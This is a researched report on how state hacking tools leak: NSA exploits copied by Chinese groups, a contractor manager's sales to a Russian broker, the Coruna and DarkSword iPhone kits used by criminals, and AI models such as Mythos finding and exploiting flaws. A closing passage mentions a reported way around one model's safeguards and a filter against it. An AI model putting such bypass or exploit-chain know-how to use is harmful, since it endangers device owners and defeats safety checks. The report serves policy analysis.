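| Average loss over ten years | 44 flaws | 40 flaws |
| Chance of losing none in ten years | Practically zero | 60% |
| Chance of losing all 100 within ten years | Practically zero | 40% |

The averages are almost the same, but an agency at risk of theft will usually see nothing go wrong for years. A clean record would be poor evidence of good security, because most agencies with a 5 percent yearly risk of theft would still have one after a decade.

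The 40 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed rate. A yearly risk of 1 percent would give about 10 percent, and a yearly risk of 10 percent would give about 65 percent. There is no good way to choose among these rates, since governments don't publish their losses and may not know about all of them. Neither 2017 study helps, because RAND's didn't address theft, as Lawfare noted at the time, and Herr and colleagues counted only people who had found a flaw independently.

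The model's treatment of rediscovery is also too simple. RAND's data suggest that new flaws are more likely to be rediscovered than old ones. Rediscoveries may also come in clusters, because a new search method can turn up many similar flaws at once. Joyce (2026) warned in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that AI models could be such a method. Clustering would make a bad year for rediscovery worse than the table implies, though it would still be unlikely to empty the whole stockpile at once.

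An agency can make its losses from theft more like its losses from rediscovery by splitting up its collection. Suppose it keeps the 100 flaws in ten separate vaults of ten, each with its own 5 percent yearly risk of theft. The average loss over ten years is still 40 flaws, and the agency is now almost certain to lose at least one vault. But the chance of losing all ten falls from 40 percent to about one in 9,000. This works only if the vaults are separate in practice. If one administrator has the keys to all of them, the agency could again lose everything at once. The CIA's task force found roughly this situation in 2017, when it criticised the lack of compartments.

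Holding fewer flaws would help too. In their RAND study, Ablon and Bogart suggest that because flaws last so long, a few spares for each product may be enough. Long lifetimes therefore make a large stockpile harder to justify, even though they make it reasonable to keep a particular flaw.

Theft also raises the risk for a single flaw. From RAND's figure alone, the board might estimate a 5.7 percent chance that someone else will learn of the flaw over the next year. Including the assumed 5 percent chance of theft raises that to 10.4 percent. A theft is also likely to do more harm than a rediscovery, since the thief may get a tested exploit along with the flaw.

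## NSA tools already in Chinese hands, as found in 2019 and 2021

When the Shadow Brokers began posting NSA tools in August 2016, two Chinese hacking groups already had some of them. One group had been installing an NSA implant on its victims' computers since March of that year, and the other had copied an NSA exploit by October 2014. Researchers discovered this only in 2019 and 2021, by comparing Chinese malware with the files the Shadow Brokers had published. The groups probably got the tools as a result of the NSA using them in its own operations.

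### Buckeye

Buckeye, also called APT3, is a hacking group active since at least 2009. Symantec, which named the group Buckeye, does not say which country it works for. But a classified NSA memo seen by the New York Times identified the group as a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security, according to *How Chinese spies got the NSA's hacking tools*, the NZ Herald's reprint of the Times's May 2019 report.

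On 31 March 2016 the group Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how the group used its own program, Bemstour, to break in through the Windows file-sharing service and install a variant of DoublePulsar, the NSA's implant. The attacks came 135 days before the Shadow Brokers' first post and more than a year before they released DoublePulsar.

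Unlike the leaked implant, the variant seemed to include code for newer versions of Windows, and it had an extra layer of disguise that Symantec thought DoublePulsar's original developers might have added. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the NSA program for running the exploits, which suggests that the group had only a few of the agency's tools.

Bemstour relied on two flaws, both zero-days in 2016. The first, which the NSA exploits EternalRomance and EternalSynergy also used, let an attacker overwrite parts of the target's memory. To do that usefully, the attacker must know where things are in memory, and Buckeye learned this through the second flaw, which none of the leaked NSA tools used. Microsoft patched the first flaw in March 2017. Symantec found the second and reported it in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it on 12 March 2019.

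Buckeye used the tools sparingly, for spying. Symantec found targets in Belgium, Luxembourg, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the Philippines, including a large telecommunications network that could have given the group access to many private messages. Symantec saw no attacks on the United States. Its researchers suggested that the group might have expected Americans to have defences against their own tools, or might not have wanted to reveal that it had the tools.

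Buckeye seemed to vanish in mid-2017, and in November American prosecutors charged three alleged members. Yet somebody kept using Bemstour and the DoublePulsar variant, with different malware, until at least September 2018. Somebody also compiled a new version of Bemstour on 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw. Symantec couldn't tell whether Buckeye had kept these two tools and replaced its others, or had passed these two on to another group.

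### An exploit rebuilt from recorded traffic

At first the case relied on one company's account, as CERT-EU's *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) cautioned. In September 2019, Lechtik and Grossman of the security company Check Point published their own analysis of Bemstour, *UPSynergy*, which argued that Buckeye had rebuilt EternalRomance from a recording of an NSA attack.

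This is possible because an exploit for the file-sharing service sends the target a series of messages. Anyone recording the target's network traffic gets the whole series, along with the implant that follows. DoublePulsar runs only in memory and disappears when the machine restarts, but it still has to cross the network to reach the machine. The recording doesn't include the program that produced the messages, so Buckeye would have had to write one.

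Bemstour shows signs of having been copied from recorded network traffic. Its code contained fixed values for some identifying numbers in file-sharing messages that normally change from one connection to the next. It also contained unused fragments of messages and what looked like the name of a computer and one of its users. A programmer copying from a recording might easily leave these details in, while one starting from scratch would have no reason to include them.

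Lechtik and Grossman also thought that Buckeye's need for its own zero-day supported their theory. EternalRomance's method of reading memory stopped working in Windows 8, so the NSA borrowed a method from another of its exploits to make EternalSynergy. With EternalSynergy, Buckeye wouldn't have needed to find a new flaw. But it could still have stolen EternalRomance alone, so the leftover fragments are better evidence for a recording. The researchers accepted that they couldn't prove their theory beyond doubt.

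The rebuilt exploit was in some ways simpler than the original. It overwrote the target's memory three times, compared with 24 times for EternalRomance, though it was slightly more likely to crash the machine. The recording probably saved Buckeye a lot of work, but the group still had to understand the Windows file-sharing service very well.

### Jian

On 14 March 2017, the day it patched EternalBlue, Microsoft also fixed a Windows flaw that Chinese hackers were already exploiting. Their exploit, later named Jian, gave full control of a computer to an intruder who already had access to it. Microsoft's *Detecting and mitigating elevation-of-privilege exploit for CVE-2017-0005* (2017) analyzed the exploit and attributed it to a group the company called ZIRCONIUM, also known as APT31, but did not mention the NSA. The NSA's version became public 18 days after the paper appeared, but almost four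 years passed before anyone published the connection.

In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021), two other Check Point researchers, describe searching for malware that shared an unusual table of settings with Jian. They expected to find more work by the same Chinese developers, but the search returned two files from the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release. One was EpMe, an exploit from the NSA's DanderSpritz toolkit that used the same flaw as Jian.

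The two exploits also shared arbitrary details that made rediscovery, which the researchers had considered, an unlikely explanation. Both created a window named "h" and a print job numbered 5, and both used the same meaningless pair of characters as the name of a printer driver. Changing these details made no difference to whether the exploit worked, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if two programmers had chosen them separately.

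There is also good evidence that Jian was copied from EpMe, rather than the reverse. EpMe dates from at least 2013, whereas the core of Jian has a time stamp of 27 October 2014 and the finished tool one of 6 May 2015. Time stamps can be wrong, but the code also suggests that EpMe came first. Exploits linked to the NSA had used the window name "h" since 2008. Jian also had special instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe had them because it shared code with EpMo, another NSA exploit, which did work on Windows 2000. Jian's makers had apparently copied those instructions without realising they were useless. They also left in a message that wrongly called the flaw an "overflow".

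The defence company Lockheed Martin detected Jian and reported it to Microsoft. The Washington Times (2021) cited a source who said Lockheed had found it on another organisation's network in the United States. If so, a Chinese group probably used an NSA exploit against an American target.

Itkin and Cohen also found that EpMo's flaw was still unpatched when the Shadow Brokers published their files in April. Microsoft fixed it 25 days later, apparently without announcing the fix. The release therefore included at least one working zero-day that was missing from Microsoft's list that night.

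The evidence for a possible third case is much weaker. The security company ESET found an NSA-linked implant disguised in a way associated with Winnti, another Chinese group. CyberScoop's original report said that the sample was uploaded to VirusTotal in 2017, the year of the leak, and that ESET couldn't rule out a researcher's experiment. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers stole another NSA-linked hacking tool, research finds* later said that Winnti had the implant years before the leak.

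### How the groups could have got the tools

Each explanation would leave different traces in the code.

| Explanation | Expected traces | Buckeye | Jian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording an NSA attack | Copied messages, including details of one particular connection | Good fit | Poor fit, because APT31 seems to have had the program files |
| Taking files from a computer the NSA had hacked | Working program files, but only for tools used there | Possible for the implant | Good fit |
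| Theft from an NSA server | Many tools, with the software for running them | Poor fit | Possible |
| Independent discovery | The same flaw, exploited with different code | Poor fit, because the implant is the NSA's | Very poor fit |

A recording of an NSA attack best explains how Buckeye got the tools. It could have come from a Chinese computer that the NSA attacked, or from a computer elsewhere that Buckeye had already broken into. Lechtik and Grossman thought a Chinese computer more likely. The NSA might be able to settle the question by checking whether the computer name left in Bemstour matches one of its former targets.

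Jian is harder to explain. Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had both the 32-bit and 64-bit Windows versions of EpMe. It could have taken them from a Chinese target, from another victim's network it was also watching, or from the NSA's infrastructure. The agency's records would help here too. If no target had received both versions by October 2014, theft from the NSA's infrastructure would look more likely.

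The NSA allegedly runs attacks through other people's computers, which makes that distinction less clear. inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025) summarises Chinese reports that the agency attacked a university through 54 hijacked servers and five proxies in 17 countries. Chinese investigators have an interest in publicising American hacking, so their reports warrant some caution.

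According to Schneier on Security's *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (2022), the Chinese company Pangu Lab noticed an intrusion in 2013 and later matched it to the NSA tools in the Shadow Brokers' files.

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools* (Schneier on Security, 2019) whether China and Russia had each stolen from the NSA or one had stolen from the other. For DoublePulsar, separate losses seem more likely, because Buckeye had a different and apparently newer version but lacked the software that the Shadow Brokers had. There isn't enough evidence to say which happened with EpMe.

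### The risk in each use

If these explanations are right, tighter security at the NSA's offices wouldn't have kept the tools secret. Major General Karl Gingrich of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, said protecting tools was a priority but "once you have used the tool, it's out there". CyberScoop's *U.S. Cyber Command knows its weapons may one day be used* reports that the command considers the target, the tool and the timing before each operation.

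Even a small risk per operation adds up quickly. If each operation has a 1 percent chance of giving the target a usable copy, the chance that at least one target has a copy after 100 operations is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. At 0.1 percent per operation, it is still about 10 percent. Nobody outside the agencies knows the real rate, and it must depend heavily on how skilled the targets are.

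Besides rationing its best tools, an agency can make a captured file harder to use. APT31 did this with Jian, whose main code was encrypted and ran only with a password from the operator. Someone who found the file without the password would have had trouble studying it. Encryption doesn't help much against a target that can watch the exploit running or record what it sends.

In *Why Are the U.S.'s Cyber Secrets Getting Stolen*, Buchanan (2019) regarded the capture of hacking tools as a risk that comes with attacking capable opponents, and noted that the NSA captures foreign hackers' tools too. He saw no clear sign of a serious mistake in the Buckeye case, and doubted that different disclosure decisions or tighter security would have changed the outcome.

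He is probably right about security, but the point about disclosure is less convincing. Neil Jenkins, a former cyber adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, told CyberScoop that the NSA should have reported the flaw to Microsoft simply because it was in Windows. If the NSA had done so a year or two before March 2016, Buckeye might still have recorded the exploit, but it would have worked only on unpatched computers. The exploit would also have lost much of its value to the NSA, so Jenkins's argument depends on how much intelligence the exploit was producing, which the agency has not disclosed.

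### The revised dates

The table compares the earliest evidence of each tool in Chinese hands with the dates when the NSA could have learned of the loss.

| | Buckeye's DoublePulsar | EpMe |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest evidence of Chinese possession | 31 March 2016 | 27 October 2014 |
| Time until the Shadow Brokers' first post | 4.5 months | 21.5 months |
| Time until researchers published the Chinese link | 37 months | 76 months |

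The files containing EpMe date from mid-2013, which suggests that the NSA kept the exploit contained for about 16 months. The real period could be longer, because the agency may have written EpMe earlier, or shorter, because APT31 needed time to copy it. There is no reliable starting date for DoublePulsar. Neither case involved EternalBlue, so the estimate that it stayed contained for up to about five years doesn't change.

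The detection lags are also uncertain. The NSA learned in August 2016 that somebody had its tools, but not that Chinese groups had them. It could have recognised EpMe in Microsoft's description of Jian in March 2017, 29 months after the earliest evidence of the copy. It might have known sooner from its own spying, since it had been tracking Buckeye for more than a decade. The agency declined to comment on Jian and had no immediate comment on Buckeye.

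Outsiders could make the connection only because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Without those files, Jian would still look like a Chinese invention, as it did to Microsoft's analysts. If a foreign service has captured other NSA tools that never leaked, outside researchers would probably attribute those to that service too.

APT31 had a working exploit for about 28 months before Microsoft patched the flaw, and Buckeye had one for at least 11 months.

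## Contractor theft and the spread of iPhone exploit kits, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2025, Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and sells exploits, bought at least eight American hacking tools from Peter Williams, a manager at the contractor that made them. In 2025 Google's researchers found an iPhone hacking kit named Coruna being used by a surveillance company's customer, then by Russian spies, and then by criminals in China. Former employees of the same contractor say it helped build Coruna, but no public evidence shows that Williams sold the kit.

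### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). He then joined Linchpin Labs, an Australian company. In 2018, the American defence contractor L3Harris bought Linchpin and another Australian company and merged them into a unit named Trenchant, which writes zero-day exploits and sells them only to the US government and its close allies.

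In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor and offered Operation Zero an exploit. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes the deal from court papers. The first contract was worth about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Operation Zero would pay part of it after confirming that the code worked, and more later if the code kept working. In December 2023 Williams signed a $2 million contract for a single tool.

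Operation Zero also agreed to pay Williams, who had inside knowledge, $10,000 a month to keep at least one tool working after software makers changed their products. It is unclear from the published accounts how much of this support he delivered. When the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, buyers and thieves got no such help from the people who wrote them.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams had permission to use that network. He copied files from it onto a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, moved them to his own computer, and removed anything that pointed to him or the company.

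In October 2024 Trenchant learned, apparently from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its tools. That month Williams became general manager, and the company had him oversee its inquiry. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the inquiry found no break-in, only that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee, whom the company later fired. That employee told TechCrunch that a colleague had said the company suspected him of stealing Chrome browser exploits. He denied stealing them, and prosecutors said Williams let him take the blame.

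In June 2025 Williams sold Operation Zero another tool for $500,000, shortly before he met FBI agents. At an interview in July he told them that a thief would probably have carried the code out on something like an external drive. In August the agents showed him their evidence, and he confessed.

### The sentence and the estimate of loss

Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. In a separate notice the same day, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia said his contracts were worth up to $4 million and that he had received $1.3 million of that.

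The government said the thefts had cost Trenchant $35 million. That number came from Williams, who told the FBI he thought two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Zero Day reported that the court later ordered him to pay the company and its parent $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay. The $35 million estimate and the $10 million order concern the company's business, not the harm to people whose phones and computers Operation Zero's customers broke into.

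The victims are hard to find. When Williams pleaded guilty, the U.S. attorney, Jeanine Pirro, said in the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* that foreign attackers had "likely used" the exploits against numerous victims, but she didn't identify any. The public court papers don't name the tools or the products they attack, so outside researchers can't search for them as they did with the Shadow Brokers' files. The company and the intelligence agencies described the damage in documents that the court sealed.

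Joshua Schulte got about 33 years for leaking the CIA's tools and related offences, more than four times as long as Williams. Williams's guilty plea must explain some of the difference, but the law also treated the two thefts differently. Schulte took government secrets, whereas Williams's lawyer could describe the stolen exploits as unclassified commercial products, a distinction that a buyer in Russia would have had little reason to care about. Each trade secrets charge against Williams carried at most ten years.

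### Why contractors are a weak point

Insiders have taken tools from the agencies too, but a contractor adds another place to steal from, with a network and staff the agency doesn't run. Trenchant also sold to several governments. Each customer that received a copy had to protect it and couldn't check how well the others protected theirs.

Buying tools can also remove a safeguard. If Trenchant's contracts included a non-disclosure agreement, the flaws its tools exploited were exempt from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the review board may never have considered whether to report them. The Justice Department did not say in its announcements whether anyone warned the makers of the affected products after the FBI discovered the theft. The NSA had apparently warned Microsoft in this way in 2017.

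The company discovered the loss in October 2024, 30 months after Williams's first deal, so the detection lag for his sales was at most 30 months. It was shorter for tools he sold later, and nobody has said which tools the company heard about that month. The discovery also helped less than it should have because the company didn't know who was responsible. Williams made at least one more sale in the ten months between the discovery and the FBI confronting him.

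### The resale market

Operation Zero, in business since 2021, offers rewards for exploits, doesn't report them to software makers, and says it sells only to customers outside NATO. In September 2023 it advertised between $200,000 and $20 million for certain phone exploits. The U.S. Treasury announced sanctions against the company and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, on the day Williams was sentenced. Treasury's statement, reposted by the forum user digicat as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

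The Treasury didn't name that user. Williams gave one possible clue when he told the FBI that a South Korean broker had been using code he recognised as his own, which he had sold to Operation Zero. After recognising it, he sold the Russians at least one more tool. His lawyer argued in court that he had picked the products he thought least likely to cause harm, but he had no control over who bought them next.

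The Treasury also sanctioned Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked hospitals with ransomware. It said he had worked with Operation Zero. That shows the broker had a contact in organised crime, but not that the gang got any of Trenchant's code.

An intelligence agency wants an exploit that works on a careful target's updated phone, so it loses interest once a patch comes out. A thief who wants cryptocurrency can still use that exploit if enough people haven't installed the patch. A broker can therefore sell the same exploit to poorer and less selective buyers as it ages, which is a plausible explanation for what happened to Coruna.

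### Coruna's three known users

Coruna contains 23 exploits arranged in five chains, each a series of exploits that together take over a device. It targets iPhones running iOS 13.0, released in September 2019, through iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. When someone opens a web page that carries the kit, a hidden part of the page checks the phone's model and software version, then loads an exploit for that version of the browser. Further exploits break out of the sandbox, which keeps the browser away from the rest of the phone, and take control of the kernel. The kit then installs an implant, without the owner doing anything except opening the page.

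Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists three users. Labels beginning with "UNC" are Google's names for groups it hasn't fully identified.

| When Google saw it | Who was using it | How they used it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | Against carefully chosen targets |
| Summer 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Through hacked Ukrainian websites, against selected iPhone users in one area |
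| End of 2025 | UNC6691, a group in China that wants money | Through fake finance websites, against visitors from anywhere |

The Chinese group used the secondhand exploits to install its own implant. The implant searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the word lists that people use to recover cryptocurrency wallets, and it had modules for stealing from 18 wallet apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google's researchers thought an AI model might have written some of the comments. The group once mistakenly used a developer version of the kit, which left the exploits' internal names readable. Google was then able to obtain the unencrypted exploits and learn the name Coruna.

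Google couldn't tell how the Coruna kit had moved from one user to the next, but thought it suggested "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". Apple had already patched every flaw, though, by the time Google saw Coruna exploit it, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The newest browser flaw in the kit had been a zero-day until Apple fixed it on 22 January 2024, about 13 months before Google first saw anyone use the kit.

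Many phones were still vulnerable to the attack. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known 'mass' iOS attack* (2026) reported that the phone security company iVerify estimated at least 42,000 devices had been affected. The article doesn't explain how iVerify counted them, and the company sells software that detects such infections. iVerify's *First Known Mass iOS Attack* (2026) called this the first known mass attack on phones by criminals using tools a state had probably built. That claim is easier to accept because Google's evidence of fake websites open to all visitors fits that description.

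### Who built Coruna

The strongest evidence about Coruna's origin is in its code. In 2023 Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from iPhones on its own office Wi-Fi and uncovered a spying campaign it named Operation Triangulation. Coruna uses two of the same flaws, which alone proves little because the details had been public for years and other people had written exploits for them. But Kaspersky's *Coruna* also found that the kit contains an updated version of the exploit used in Triangulation, along with four others built on the same foundation. In a later statement, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that one author had written the kernel exploits for both.

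Whoever made Coruna was therefore probably involved in Triangulation, or had its source code. Kaspersky's analysis doesn't name a country. The Russian government blames the United States for Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment. Russia would have had a motive to make the accusation whether or not it was true.

iVerify reached a similar view by another route. Its co-founder Rocky Cole pointed to the quality of the code and to comments that read like the in-jokes of American defence programmers. Google also found comments in native English, but people write native English in Britain and Australia as well. iVerify's own wording varied on the day of the announcement. The press release spoke of "some evidence" of a leaked American framework, while iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) called American origin very likely in one place and stated it as fact in another.

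Two former L3Harris employees made the most specific claim when they told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes the TechCrunch report. The employees' account fits the code and the English comments, so Trenchant's involvement is likely, but no document or named witness has confirmed it.

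### Did Williams sell it?

Williams could have been the source of the Coruna leak. He was selling Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker during the years when Coruna must have got out, and its second known user was a suspected Russian espionage group. The post on Schneier's blog says it "seems" that a Trenchant employee sold the kit to the Russian government, but describes TechCrunch's explanation as speculation.

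No public evidence directly ties the theft to Coruna. The court papers don't mention the kit. They describe eight components, each of which could hold several exploits, but nobody has matched any of the components to Coruna's 23 exploits. The first Coruna user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer. That doesn't look like a direct sale from Operation Zero to Russian intelligence, though a broker could have supplied both.

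The dates don't settle whether Williams sold Coruna. Its code checks for iOS 17.2, which Apple released in December 2023, so Kaspersky assumes the developers finished this version at about that time. Williams couldn't have sold that version in 2022, but he went on selling until June 2025 and had promised updates for at least one tool. Someone else at Trenchant could also have taken Coruna, or it could have leaked from a customer or been captured during an operation. The evidence makes Williams a reasonable suspect for this loss but doesn't establish that he was responsible.

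### DarkSword

On 18 March 2026, two weeks after its Coruna report, Google described a second iPhone exploit kit, DarkSword. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) said several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups had used the kit since at least November 2025. DarkSword links six flaws to take over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7, which are much newer than the versions Coruna could attack.

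Larsen, in *DarkSword*, lists the kit's users in the order Google saw them. The first, in November 2025, attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a site that imitated Snapchat. The Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense followed soon afterwards. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna against Ukrainians that summer, was using DarkSword from December. A group that acquires two such kits within a year probably has a regular supplier.

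In Ukraine, the attackers planted DarkSword on the websites of a regional news outlet and a local court. The security company Lookout compared it to a hit-and-run because it steals data within minutes and then removes its traces. On 30 September, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* that the Ukrainian government still listed DarkSword among the tools attackers were using against its people.

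Nobody has publicly established who wrote DarkSword. Surveillance companies were among its first known users, so it may have been a commercial product from the start. Without better evidence, it shouldn't count as another leak from a state's stockpile.

By late March somebody had reportedly put DarkSword on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This report comes from Fixed Intel, which summarises other outlets' articles, so it is weak evidence. If the report is right, DarkSword went from private sales to a free download in about four months, and the second half of its history resembles the Shadow Brokers' release more than Coruna's gradual spread.

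### The advertising campaign of 2026

Criminals were using both kits on a larger scale by the summer. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026), of the advertising security company Confiant, traced an operation that bought online advertisements and sent anyone who tapped one to a page that attacked their iPhone. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026, they linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation. Its advertisements targeted people in over 47 countries. These figures don't measure how many phones the operators infected.

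In mid-November one of the operation's servers exposed its source code. A program checked each visitor's version of iOS, from 13.0 to 26, and picked one of four kits. Coruna handled old versions and DarkSword newer ones. SilkPath was meant for the versions in between, and GhostWave for phones patched against DarkSword. Important files for SilkPath and GhostWave were missing from the exposed code, so it doesn't show that either worked.

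The operators' system also recorded which advertising channel had brought in each victim whose wallet they emptied. The operators added a way to deliver the exploit kits to the public, but hadn't written the kits themselves, according to Roshan and Stein.

In a separate attack on 16 November, hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations stole payment card details and sent exploits to visitors' iPhones. Those exploits also came from Coruna and DarkSword.

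### How this differs from 2017

The Shadow Brokers' public release let attackers and defenders start work on the same day. A private sale limits the number of attackers at first, but it also leaves defenders with nothing to study until they catch someone using the tool. Google took most of 2025 to collect all of Coruna.

| | EternalBlue | Coruna |
|---|---|---|
| How attackers got it | Free public release | Probably resale |
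| What the victim had to do | Nothing | Open a web page |
| From patch to first known mass attack | 59 days | About 23 months |
| Scale of that attack | Hundreds of thousands of computers | At least 42,000 phones, by iVerify's estimate |

Coruna's smaller numbers don't necessarily mean that phone owners were better protected, because WannaCry was a worm that spread on its own, while Coruna's users had to lure each victim to a web page. Still, patches probably reach phones faster than they reached hospital computers in 2017, because Apple makes both the phone and its software and sends updates directly to owners, who don't need an IT department to install them. The criminals began their mass campaign almost two years after the relevant patch, when most iPhone users had presumably updated, and still found tens of thousands of victims.

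The harm is also harder to add up than the damage from the 2017 attacks, which was obvious within days. Someone who taps an advertisement and loses their cryptocurrency may never learn that an exploit was involved, or where it came from. There is no estimate of the total stolen with Coruna or DarkSword. A government deciding how much to spend on guarding its tools could easily underestimate damage spread across thousands of separate thefts.

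### The three measures for Coruna

The start and end of the containment period are both uncertain. If the developers finished this version of the kit around December 2023, and the surveillance vendor's customer wasn't supposed to have it, Coruna stayed contained for 14 months at most. Google doesn't name the vendor, so the customer might have been a legitimate buyer. In that case, the first known unauthorised user was the suspected Russian group, and the upper limit would be 18 to 20 months. Some of the exploits are older than the finished kit and may have got out separately.

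Nobody can calculate a detection lag for the Coruna kit, because no owner has come forward. The public learned of it on 3 March 2026, about a year after Google first caught part of it. If the kit was Trenchant's, the company may have known of the loss sooner, since it had learned by October 2024 that some of its tools were missing.

By November 2026, the exposure window had lasted at least 21 months, counting from Google's first sighting of Coruna. Criminals were still using Coruna to target iPhones whose owners had gone almost 34 months without installing the patch for the newest browser flaw it exploits.

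## AI models as state hacking tools and how well access to them has been held, 2025 and 2026

The earlier leaks contained only finished work. Someone who copied EternalBlue got one exploit, which lost much of its value as people installed Microsoft's patch. By 2026 AI models could find flaws and write exploits on request, so an agency that lost an exploit could ask for another, and so could anyone else with access to the model. The best-documented of these models is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Within two weeks the NSA was reportedly using it, and a few outsiders had been using it without permission since the first day.

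### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos little help in finding vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked Mythos in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. Mythos read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report if it found something. The researchers started each copy on a different file to avoid getting the same bug hundreds of times. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

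They reported thousands of serious flaws, including zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and it let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Mythos could also write the exploits. For 17 years, file servers running another operating system, FreeBSD, had copied part of each login message into a space too small for it. An attacker could use the overflow to make the server run their own instructions. Mythos's instructions took up more than 1,000 bytes and the flaw left room for only 200, so Mythos split them across six messages. The exploit gave anyone on the internet full control of the server, and no human helped after the first request.

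Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, the researchers gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. It wrote some of its exploits in hours, and professional testers said the same work would have taken them weeks.

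Mythos found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them over a network. In April, outsiders couldn't check most of the claims because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. The company published digital fingerprints of some of the hidden reports so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

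### What was new

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant gains on multi-step simulated attacks.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separated writing exploits from finding flaws. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 2 to 3 months ahead.

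Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations in Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving selected defenders early access. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already been using other AI tools, and Mythos found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

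The part that clearly improved is also the part that used to take agencies a long time. EternalBlue took the NSA almost a year.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

In February 2026, the Defense Department moved to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos anyway.

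The NSA tested Anthropic's Mythos model on Microsoft's software and compared it with the agency's other tools, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials who described the tests didn't say what Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about it. Whenever the NSA finds a new flaw in Windows, it has to decide whether to tell Microsoft, as it had to with EternalBlue. A model like Mythos could require that decision far more often than the Vulnerabilities Equities Process was designed to handle.

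In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, presented this as the agency using the model in attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) noted more cautiously that the reporting relied on anonymous sources and that nobody had confirmed the model's use in offensive missions. The NSA has strong reasons to use Mythos in attacks, but the evidence that it used the model to look for flaws is better than the evidence that it used the results against anyone.

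DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) that parts of the agency then lost access to the newer Mythos 5. The government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. Anthropic responded on 12 June by switching both models off for everyone. According to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), the government was worried about an Amazon report describing a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the report's importance but trained a filter that it said blocked the method more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the order within weeks.

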